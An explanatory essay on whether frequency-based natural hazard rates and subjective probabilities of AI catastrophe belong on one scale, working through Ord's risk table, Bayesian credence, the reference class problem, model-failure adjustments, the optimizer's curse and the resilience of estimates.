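# Comparing Natural Hazard Rates with Subjective Estimates of AI Catastrophe

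## The two kinds of figure and how they came to be compared

An estimate of existential risk is a number for the chance that humanity suffers a disaster from which it never recovers. Researchers have made such estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI), and they often print them in one list. The best-known list is Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It gives his best estimate, hazard by hazard, of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

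| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
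| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

On these numbers, AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets, and 1,000 times as dangerous as all natural risks together. Supervolcanoes make up nearly the whole natural total, from which Ord excludes pandemics because modern society has changed how diseases arise and spread. If the hazards are independent, all the entries on his list combine to about 18%, close to his overall estimate of 1 in 6, and AI accounts for more than half of that.

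### What Ord meant by the numbers

In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that the table contains his own subjective estimates, which he kept separate from the numbers in the body of the book. There he had tried to give numbers that scientists would stand by, such as the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth. The table's asteroid row is also subjective, because nobody knows whether people would survive such an impact or how much stockpiled food would help. He gave estimates anyway because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a book calling risks "serious" and leave readers to guess whether that meant one in a million or something far higher.

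His total also allows for people reacting to the danger. If humanity carries on mostly ignoring these risks, his best guess is about 1 in 3.

Ord asks readers to treat the numbers as orders of magnitude and not as completely objective, and he warns in the table's caption that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly confident, and thought that the order of magnitude might still be uncertain after a decade of study. A commenter on the post noticed that a factor of three is about the square root of ten, which is the largest error that rounding to the nearest power of ten can introduce. The range in the caption may therefore reflect Ord's rounding as much as his uncertainty about the risks.

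Ord declined to issue new figures in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. On AI he saw a mixed picture. He welcomed the new attention from governments, worried about the race between the largest technology companies, and could not say whether the shift to language models had raised or lowered the risk.

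Other people's estimates have since circulated widely. The columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls the term, short for "probability of doom", "suddenly mainstream", and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about 50%. Side-by-side comparisons have also spread. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares AI with solar flares, supervolcanoes and pandemics and ranks it highest, but acknowledges that the literature on all four is speculative.

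### Where a probability comes from

A probability can rest on counted events, on a physical model or on somebody's judgement, and all of these went into Ord's table.

A *frequency-based rate* is a probability per year or century that an analyst infers from how often an event of that kind has occurred. Supereruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock, have such a rate because geologists can count past ones from the debris and collapsed craters they left. Ord puts the chance of another in the next century at about 1 in 200. To infer a rate, an analyst has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply its rate. This is easy for eruptions above a stated size but not for AI. If the class is earlier technologies, there are no human extinctions to count. Ord instead compares humans to blackbirds and orangutans, whose fate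 now depends on a more intelligent species, and that class looks much worse for humans.

Astronomers have plotted the orbits of the large asteroids near the Earth and can calculate where they will go, which gives a better estimate of the risk than counting past impacts. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord put the chance for the coming century at least a hundred times lower, because none of the known asteroids of that size is on course to hit.

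The AI figure comes from judgement. Ord thought there was about a 50% chance that someone would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, which gives about a 10% chance overall (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). Critics can say which of the two probabilities they disagree with, but no record or physical law determines either one. Surveys are another source of such judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters gave probabilities for major AI harms, often under specific scenarios of AI progress.

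A number of this sort is a *credence*: a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, also known as a subjective probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, set out the two traditions behind the two kinds of figure. For a frequentist, probabilities reflect how often things happen over repeated observations. For a Bayesian, they are beliefs. A Bayesian starts with a prior belief in a hypothesis H and revises it on evidence E by Bayes' theorem:

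P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

In most of science the prior, P(H), matters little because accumulating evidence outweighs it. Beard and colleagues point out that the prior matters far more for existential risk because there is so little evidence.

Two equal credences can therefore have very different amounts of evidence behind them. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it adds to the weight either way. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has just picked it up may both say 50% for heads, but only the first person's answer has much weight. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses one set of terms for how likely a finding is and another for how confident it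 is in the finding, while Ord's table gives only a probability for each risk.

### Matching the period and the event

Some sources give rates per year and others rates per century. If an event has probability *p* in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − (1 − *p*)^100

For small *p* this is about 100*p*, so an annual chance of 1 in 20,000 becomes about 1 in 200 per century. The approximation is inaccurate for larger values, since 1% a year comes to 63% over a century rather than 100%. The formula 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/100) converts a century figure *P* to an annual one, and it turns Ord's 10% for AI into about 1 in 950 per year.

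That last conversion is arithmetically correct but describes Ord's view poorly, because the formula assumes the same chance every year. That assumption is reasonable for volcanoes, but Ord's AI risk comes from a particular transition, which in 2020 he did not think could really happen the following year. Likewise, someone who sees a 10% chance of AI catastrophe in the next decade need not accept the 65% per century that the formula gives, since she may expect the danger to pass after the transition. It is safer to convert the natural rate to the period the AI forecast covers. Ord's supervolcano estimate, for example, becomes roughly 1 in 100,000 over a decade.

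Two figures are comparable only if they cover the same event as well as the same period. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of prospects from which humanity never recovers, so the chance of extinction can never exceed the chance of existential catastrophe. A vaguer category such as "extremely bad outcome" may also include disasters from which people would recover. Comparing an extinction figure for asteroids with an "extremely bad outcome" figure for AI therefore makes AI look worse simply because the AI figure covers more outcomes. Ord's estimates for supereruptions show how large the effect can be. He gives a 1 in 200 chance of an eruption and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one, which is fifty times lower.

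Extinction is easily confused with the broader category of existential catastrophe. Wiblin introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction. In reply, Ord described the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. His AI estimate therefore includes a future in which people are alive but no longer in charge. Irving's 50% is for the narrower event of everybody dying, so he and Ord are further apart than 50% and 10% suggest, leaving aside the periods they had in mind. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoids this confusion by stating at the outset that he means only extinction by AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes his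 title from a phrase of Samuel Marks's and asks which outcomes are similarly bad. Without an answer, two people can give the same number for different events.

"Unaligned AI" is also ambiguous. MichaelA could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 covers only systems that pursue goals at odds with their operators', or also systems with good goals that make catastrophic mistakes, obedient systems used by a tyrant, and systems that merely upset the nuclear balance. If the figure covers only some of these, Ord's estimate of the total risk from AI could be higher than the table suggests.

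### Why people compare the figures

People compare the two kinds of figure mostly to set priorities. Money and researchers are limited, and Beard and colleagues argue that nobody can rank hazards, or trade one against another, without quantifying them in some way. Gowers gives an example. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but reconsidered after a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, left research for AI safety. The argument for following Tsimerman is that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, multiplying that reduction by the world's population would give more than eight million expected lives saved. The same calculation for asteroids, treating Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 as the chance that everyone dies, gives about eight thousand lives for removing the risk altogether. The comparison depends on whether the two probabilities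 can go into the same formula.

The other motive for the comparison is to ask whether the danger from AI is worth accepting because AI might reduce other dangers, for instance by helping to deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic. By Ord's estimates, natural hazards are far too small to justify the risk. Eliminating all of them for a century would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, while AI would raise it by 1 in 10. Preventing engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30, would count for much more. Weighing natural risk against AI risk in this way also combines a figure based on hazard rates with a subjective estimate.

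### How researchers have produced the estimates

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded the methods behind them. The grades are informal and range from very low to high. The table leaves out a fourth criterion, usefulness for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Applied to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Existential risk overall |
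| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Volcanoes, asteroids, space weather, pandemics, nuclear war, physics experiments |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | None directly |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | Asteroids, climate, pandemics |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Existential risk overall, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
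| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | AI, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
| Weighted opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | None |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Existential risk overall |

The analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The most famous, the doomsday argument, is based on where people alive today probably fall in human history from beginning to end. People have used it to estimate both a 20% chance of extinction within a century and a chance below 2.5% that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years.

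Modelling starts from something observable. In the simplest version, a researcher calculates the average interval between past events, or fits a curve to small disasters and extrapolates to estimate the chance of a huge one. For an event without precedent, she can multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. A fault tree does this systematically, working back from the failure through "and" and "or" branches. A Bayesian network also allows the branches to depend on each other.

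The remaining methods rely on opinion. They include a single author's guess, surveys, forecasts weighted by track record, and the Delphi technique, in which experts see anonymous summaries of each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Pooled estimates can be inconsistent with each other. A group's median probability that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by its median probability that superintelligence then kills everyone, can differ substantially from its median probability of extinction by superintelligence.

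The survey only partly supports the usual contrast between measured natural risks and guessed AI risk. Every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on opinion, but extrapolation from past events, the method behind many natural-hazard rates, scored *low* for rigour, below a plain opinion survey. This is partly because the same model can give very different results. Two teams used one simple model to estimate the chance of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Asteroid researchers can make much better estimates because they have astronomical models to adapt. The quality of estimates therefore varies a good deal among natural hazards, as well as between them and AI.

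Writers on risk have given four answers to whether such figures belong on one scale. Some say they do, because all of them, including the asteroid figure, are degrees of belief. Others would keep AI probabilities out of policy altogether, because no method yet justifies using them there. Supporters of imprecise probability would replace the single numbers with ranges, wide where evidence is thin, and compare those. Analysts of deep uncertainty would plan without probabilities, looking for measures that work reasonably well across many possible futures.

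## The case for one scale: every figure is a degree of belief

For a Bayesian, every figure in a table like Ord's is a degree of belief, including the one for asteroids. Asteroids move so predictably that an astronomer who knew every orbit exactly could give a probability close to 0 or 1 that a large one will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The figure in the table reflects what people do not know about the orbits. It is based on far stronger evidence than Ord's 10% for AI, but both figures are measures of how strongly someone with the available evidence should expect the event.

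### Beliefs as betting odds

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the modern form of this view. Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs by what people do. Anyone who walks to the station is in effect betting that the train will run. A woman who would pay at most 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if some claim is true has a credence of 10% in that claim.

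Betting also gives a reason for credences to obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% that a catastrophe will happen and 95% that it will not. She will pay 10p for a ticket worth £1 if it happens and 95p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. Together the tickets cost £1.05 and pay exactly £1, so she loses 5p whatever happens. Anyone whose credences break the rules of probability will likewise accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss.

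A bet that pays only if everyone dies is worthless, even to someone certain that everyone will, because nobody could collect the winnings. Two people can instead agree that the pessimist takes money now and repays more later if humanity still exists. At a 10% credence in extinction, and ignoring interest, £90 now for £100 later is fair. In practice, interest, the risk of default and the pessimist's wish to spend while she can would also affect the price, making it a less precise measure of her credence. How much she would give up for a safeguard is a more natural test, but it also depends on how bad she thinks extinction would be.

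De Finetti drew the most radical conclusion, writing "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reprints with a commentary. He compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. For him, probability required only that somebody be uncertain, whether about the future, a badly recorded past or a sum nobody had done. On his view, a person can reasonably assign a 1 in 10 credence to some distant digit of π being a 5, although mathematics fixes the digit. Harold Jeffreys, another founder of modern Bayesian statistics, disagreed about a similar case. He thought that the 10,000th digit of *e* being a 5 was either certain or impossible, even if nobody knew which. Orbital mechanics fixes the asteroid's path much as mathematics fixes the digit.

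De Finetti's view also removes a distinction that many economists take from Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated *risk*, where people can calculate the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot. As *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains, a subjectivist can find a person's probability for any event from the odds at which she would bet on it, so nothing separates uncertainty from risk.

Some credences are still better than others. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stressed that for de Finetti "subjective" did not mean "anything goes", and that people should take full account of what they know. The betting argument, however, does not require them to. It rules out the woman's two credences that add up to 105%, but it allows someone to put AI extinction at 95%, or at one in a trillion, provided that his other credences fit. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against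 quoting probabilities of AI doom, mainly objects that a set of beliefs can be coherent without any connection to the world. A Bayesian therefore needs some account of how evidence constrains a credence.

### How records and known chances constrain a credence

De Finetti supplied part of that account with *exchangeability*. Someone treats a series of coin tosses as exchangeable if her credence in any sequence of results depends only on the number of heads and tails, not their order. De Finetti proved that someone who treats an endless series this way must reason exactly as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads, which she learns about by watching. Unless she ruled out the truth at the start, her credence in heads on the next toss moves towards the observed frequency.

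Suppose one person starts with a 50% credence in heads, as if she had seen one head in two tosses. Another starts at 1%, as if he had seen one head in a hundred tosses. After they both watch the same 10,000 tosses, 5,000 of them heads, her credence in heads on the next toss is 5,001/10,002, or 50.0%, and his is 5,001/10,100, or 49.5%. The shared evidence has reduced a fiftyfold difference to about half a percentage point. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with filling the gap between frequency and degree of belief and making subjective probability credible to statisticians.

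On this view, a frequency-based rate for eruptions is the degree of belief that people with different starting opinions converge on when they have seen enough eruptions and think the past ones resemble the next. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so people who start far apart can still disagree widely without making a mistake in reasoning.

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), kept credences but thought de Finetti wrong to abolish objective chance. A radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anybody believes about it. Lewis linked the two in what he called the *Principal Principle*. If C is a reasonable starting credence function, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is *x*, and E is any other admissible evidence, then

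C(A given X and E) = *x*

Someone who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should thus have a credence of 50% in heads. If she learns that the coin landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses but is still sure of the chance, her credence should stay at 50%, because past tosses bear on the next one only through what they suggest about the chance. Evidence that bears on the outcome more directly, such as a report from someone who saw the coin land, is *inadmissible*.

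People are rarely sure of a chance, and Lewis's rule for that case matters more here. A person should average over the chances she thinks possible, weighting each by her credence in it. In his example someone has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

The same calculation applies to volcanoes. A geologist evenly split between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a supereruption this century should have a credence of about 1 in 180, which is about half the higher estimate but more than five times the lower one.

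Philosophers still argue over the details. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) find a tension between the Principal Principle and the standard Bayesian treatment of conditional beliefs, and think one version of objective Bayesianism, which puts stricter limits on reasonable credences, handles the problem better. But hardly anyone disputes the ordinary cases, where the principle gives a good reason to adopt a well-established hazard rate as one's credence. It doesn't help with AI until somebody forms reasonable credences about the chances there, which is hard to do.

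### Frequencies also need a chosen class

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek challenged the idea that frequencies don't depend on judgement. A single event belongs to many classes. A man's chance of dying this year depends on whether an insurer counts him among men of fifty, smokers or people who live in Scotland, and the insurer cannot determine which class to use by counting deaths. Hájek argued that every interpretation of probability meets some version of this problem, except those that give no guidance about what to believe.

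This supports the case for one scale, because somebody has to choose the reference class for an eruption rate too. But it also weakens the case, because pure subjectivism is one of the views that Hájek accused of giving no guidance. Cosmos Institute uses his argument against AI estimates. An AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and nothing settles which description the probability should be based on.

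Hájek's argument shows that everybody has to choose a reference class, but the choice can be harder in some cases than in others. An insurer can try several classes on millions of customers and see which give accurate predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once does ease the problem, although statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. Human extinction is clearly an individual case. Natural rates therefore involve judgement, but they could still involve much less of it than estimates of AI catastrophe.

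### One-off events and choices that cannot wait

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that probabilities make sense for unique events, a point constantly disputed in public arguments about AI. Everyone accepts a sentence such as "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050". But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, and listeners will want to know how the two compare. Percentages express the difference better than more and more adverbs would.

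Alexander says a probability does not have to show how much evidence supports it. He would give 50% for a fair coin and also for an unfamiliar process with two possible outcomes, labelled at random. Similarly, "no" is a good answer both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although excellent studies have tested the first claim and nobody has studied the second because nobody has suggested it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

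Alexander also argues that such estimates work in practice. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might give a president a 17% chance of being impeached. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used its numbers would make more money than one who used random numbers. If a critic insists that these are not really probabilities, Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in the same way. He estimates a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100.

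This last step is weak because the 20%, unlike the 17%, has no track record behind it. As Cosmos Institute replies, calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole set of answers, mostly to questions with short deadlines and a history of similar cases, and no such set exists for human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and would keep AI probabilities out of policy. Alexander concedes that people hold AI probabilities more lightly than probabilities about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. That is convincing as advice on how to talk, but it doesn't establish that a government should act on the number.

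On that question the Bayesian can point out that governments act anyway. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that wherever doing nothing is one of the options, we have to use rough probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after seals in its booster rockets failed in the cold. Engineers at the firm that supplied the seals had argued for hours against launching. They had no large statistical trials to cite, but ignoring them until they had better statistics would have meant launching. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's own engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100.

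Price adds that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. He also anticipates the objection, known as *Pascal's mugging*, that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are very far from tiny. This is true, but his reply relies on the estimates whose standing is in dispute.

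His limit is also too low to help a government divide money among the risks in a table, because nearly all of them exceed it. A forecaster who puts AI catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 20% are both so far above 1 in 10 million that they agree on taking AI seriously, and the difference between them hardly matters. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets is above the limit too, if the limit applies to a century.

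### Allowing for a flawed calculation

If every figure is a credence, each should reflect the quality of its evidence. Bayesians have ways to account for weak evidence when setting a number, and one of them applies most strongly to calculated risks, which usually look like the reliable figures in the table.

When a scientist calculates that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening, she has found its probability on the assumption that her argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and allow for both possibilities:

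P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks excellent and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe would still be very unlikely if it were flawed, again 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

Given these inputs, the probability is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the calculated risk of 1 in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the calculated figure barely affects the total.

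A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which journals retracted about 6 in 100,000, and whose authors estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers also escape retraction. Biomedicine may be a poor guide to physics, so the three authors suggest breaking the problem into parts and asking whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

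P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

Each kind of failure has happened before. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

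The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The argument did have a gap. The physicists had treated the survival of the Earth and Moon under cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was lower, at under 1 in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not always make a risk look worse.

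Doubt about the argument behind an estimate of 1 in a billion raises the estimate, because nearly every other value is higher. Similarly, doubt lowers an estimate that is close to certainty, while it can move a middling one in either direction.

Allowing for unsound arguments changes the comparison between natural hazards and AI. Suppose the argument behind a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe has an even chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The formula gives (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 0.5), or 5.5%. This large doubt cuts the AI figure by slightly less than half, while a tiny doubt multiplied the billion-to-one figure by a thousand, so the ratio between them falls from 100 million to about 55,000. Ord may already have made such allowances in his table, but anyone who compares a calculated natural risk with a forecaster's AI estimate should make the adjustment first.

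The total risk is hard to estimate well because nobody has a good way to find P(X given not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit this for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. Independent arguments help a good deal, because if two each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Asteroid researchers, for example, can check their orbital calculations against the record of past impacts. For most very small risks, though, somebody has to guess one term in the total. This is good support for the Bayesian claim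 that calculated and judged figures are the same kind of quantity.

### Pulling a weak estimate towards a prior

Allowing for model failure mostly raises very small estimates. Another adjustment lowers large estimates when the evidence for them is poor. It is based on the *optimizer's curse*, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Someone who estimates the value of several options, with errors that average out to zero, and picks the option with the highest estimate will on average be disappointed, because she has selected partly for value and partly for errors that made the option look better. If three options are all worth nothing and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85.

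A reader who looks for the largest hazard on a list is selecting in the same way, and the AI entry is both the largest on Ord's list and one of the least certain. The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, giving noisier estimates less weight. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) names two philanthropic researchers, Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, who had applied this kind of remedy to choosing charities. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made his case in 2011.

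For small probabilities the sum is easiest in powers of ten, so that −4 stands for 1 in 10,000 and −1 for 1 in 10. Suppose a critic's prior for a catastrophe is a bell curve centred on −4 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of her belief between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A forecaster then gives an estimate of −1, or 10%. Each number gets a weight of one over the square of its spread. If the critic thinks that forecasts like this have a typical error of 1.5 powers of ten, the new centre is

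(−4 × 1 + −1 × 1/1.5²) / (1 + 1/1.5²) ≈ −3.1

If she thinks the typical error is only 0.1, the estimate overwhelms her prior:

| Typical error of the estimate | New centre | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 powers of ten | −3.1 | 0.08% (1 in 1,200) | 0.5% (1 in 190) |
| 0.1 powers of ten | −1.0 | 9.3% | 9.6% |

The same 10% forecast therefore leads to very different credences depending on how much the critic trusts it, and those credences already reflect any weakness in the evidence.

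In the uncertain case the mean is about six times the median, because an error of a factof ten upwards raises an average much more than the same error downwards lowers it. For example, someone evenly divided between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 has a midpoint of 1 in 1,000 on the scale of powers of ten, but an average of about 1 in 200. Under Lewis's rule for uncertain chances, the critic should use the average, and so act on 0.5% rather than 0.08%. (The bell curve puts a small amount of belief above 100%, which is impossible, but removing it barely changes the result.) Even after reducing a 10% forecast this heavily, the critic still has a figure about fifty times Ord's 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks.

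### Which prior?

The critic's answer depends more on her prior, for which she has offered no evidence yet, than on the forecast. With the typical error at 1.5, moving her prior by one power of ten changes the median about fivefold, while moving the forecast by the same amount changes it about twofold. If she centres her prior on 1 in 100 and keeps everything else the same, the median rises from 0.08% to 2%.

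A prior centred on 1 in 10,000, Ord's total for natural risks, would make sense if AI were like a natural hazard, but there seems little reason to think it is. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander infers a low prior from the fact that most technologies have not destroyed the world. He then points out that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so it should not be treated as a typical technology either. Ord's comparison with species that met a more intelligent one would put the prior higher still. Choosing a prior therefore raises the reference class problem again.

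Even someone starting from total ignorance has to choose how to divide the possibilities. Alexander says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%, but that figure assumes only two possibilities. If she gives equal weight to extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster, the probability of extinction is one third.

Critics also risk applying the correction twice. A forecaster who says 10% has usually already considered base rates and adjusted her figure up or down. If so, her 10% already combines a prior with the evidence, and a critic who pulls it towards the same prior counts that prior twice. The method suits raw measurements, such as the output of a model that doesn't account for base rates. A critic who applies it to a considered opinion needs to explain what the forecaster left out.

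Coverage Critic doubts the remedy for related reasons. The title's phrase, "wrong-way reduction", means replacing a messy problem with one that looks tidier but is no easier to solve. That criticism seems right about the arithmetic here, because the prior, the spread and the error size are all guesses. The arithmetic is still useful for a more modest purpose, which is making someone who dismisses a 10% forecast as "too speculative" state what she believed beforehand and how unreliable she thinks the forecast is. She will often find that her own figure is too large to ignore.

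### Resilience and the value of finding out

Equal credences can still differ in weight after these adjustments. The woman who held her 50% as if she had seen two tosses of a coin would move to 67% after a single head. Someone who had watched 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, would move only to 50.005%. The second credence has more *resilience*, meaning that new evidence is expected to move it less. Lewis took the term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms and used it for the stable uncertainty that comes from being sure of a chance. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), James Joyce used the idea to answer the complaint that credences ignore the weight of evidence. Joyce argues that the weight shows in how concentrated a person's beliefs about the underlying chance are, and in how stable they stay as data come in.

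Resilience affects whether to pay for research, although it makes no difference to a simple bet settled today. For example, a government might assign a credence of 10% to each of two hazards, either of which would cause a loss of 100 units. A safeguard against either costs 5 units. The government is sure that the chance of hazard A is 10%, but it thinks the chance of hazard B is equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

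If the government has to decide now, it should buy the safeguard in both cases, paying 5 to avoid an expected loss of 10. But suppose a study could first reveal the true chance of B. If the chance is 19%, the government buys the safeguard for 5. If it is 1%, the government doesn't buy it and accepts an expected loss of 1. The average cost is then (5 + 1)/2 = 3 instead of 5, so the study is worth up to 2 units, while a study of A is worth nothing.

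Low resilience does not guarantee that research is worthwhile. If the safeguard cost only half a unit, the government would buy it whether the chance of B was 1% or 19%, so the study would waste money. Waiting for the results would also carry a risk if the hazard might strike before the study ended.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to adjusting a probability for doubts and then acting on the result like any other probability. This treats a well-grounded case and a shaky one alike once their numbers match, although intuitively people should be more hesitant to act on reasoning they trust less. A Bayesian can explain much of this hesitation, because it makes sense to hold back when more evidence is coming or the action would be hard to undo, and both are common. She can also say that the number should already include the doubts, so hesitating over them again counts them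 twice. But she cannot justify hesitation that remains when the decision is final and no more evidence is coming, and she considers it a mistake, while supporters of imprecise probability think it is reasonable.

The objection that a single number leaves something out is still correct for a number in a table. Suppose that hazards A and B can each strike in any of ten successive periods, and that the chance in each period is the same and independent of the others. For A, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. For B, it is the average of the results for 1% and 19%, or 49%. This difference follows from the ordinary rules of probability without any new evidence, but a reader who sees "10% per period" beside both hazards would not know about it. It comes from the government's beliefs about the two chances, which the table omits. A Bayesian can fix this by publishing those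 beliefs in full.

That is easy for a coin, where the possible chances run from 0 to 1 and everyone agrees on how to treat a toss as evidence. For AI, somebody has to decide which hypotheses to include and what would count as evidence for each. The spread of a forecaster's beliefs is therefore also a judgement, and she may be as wrong about it as about the 10%.

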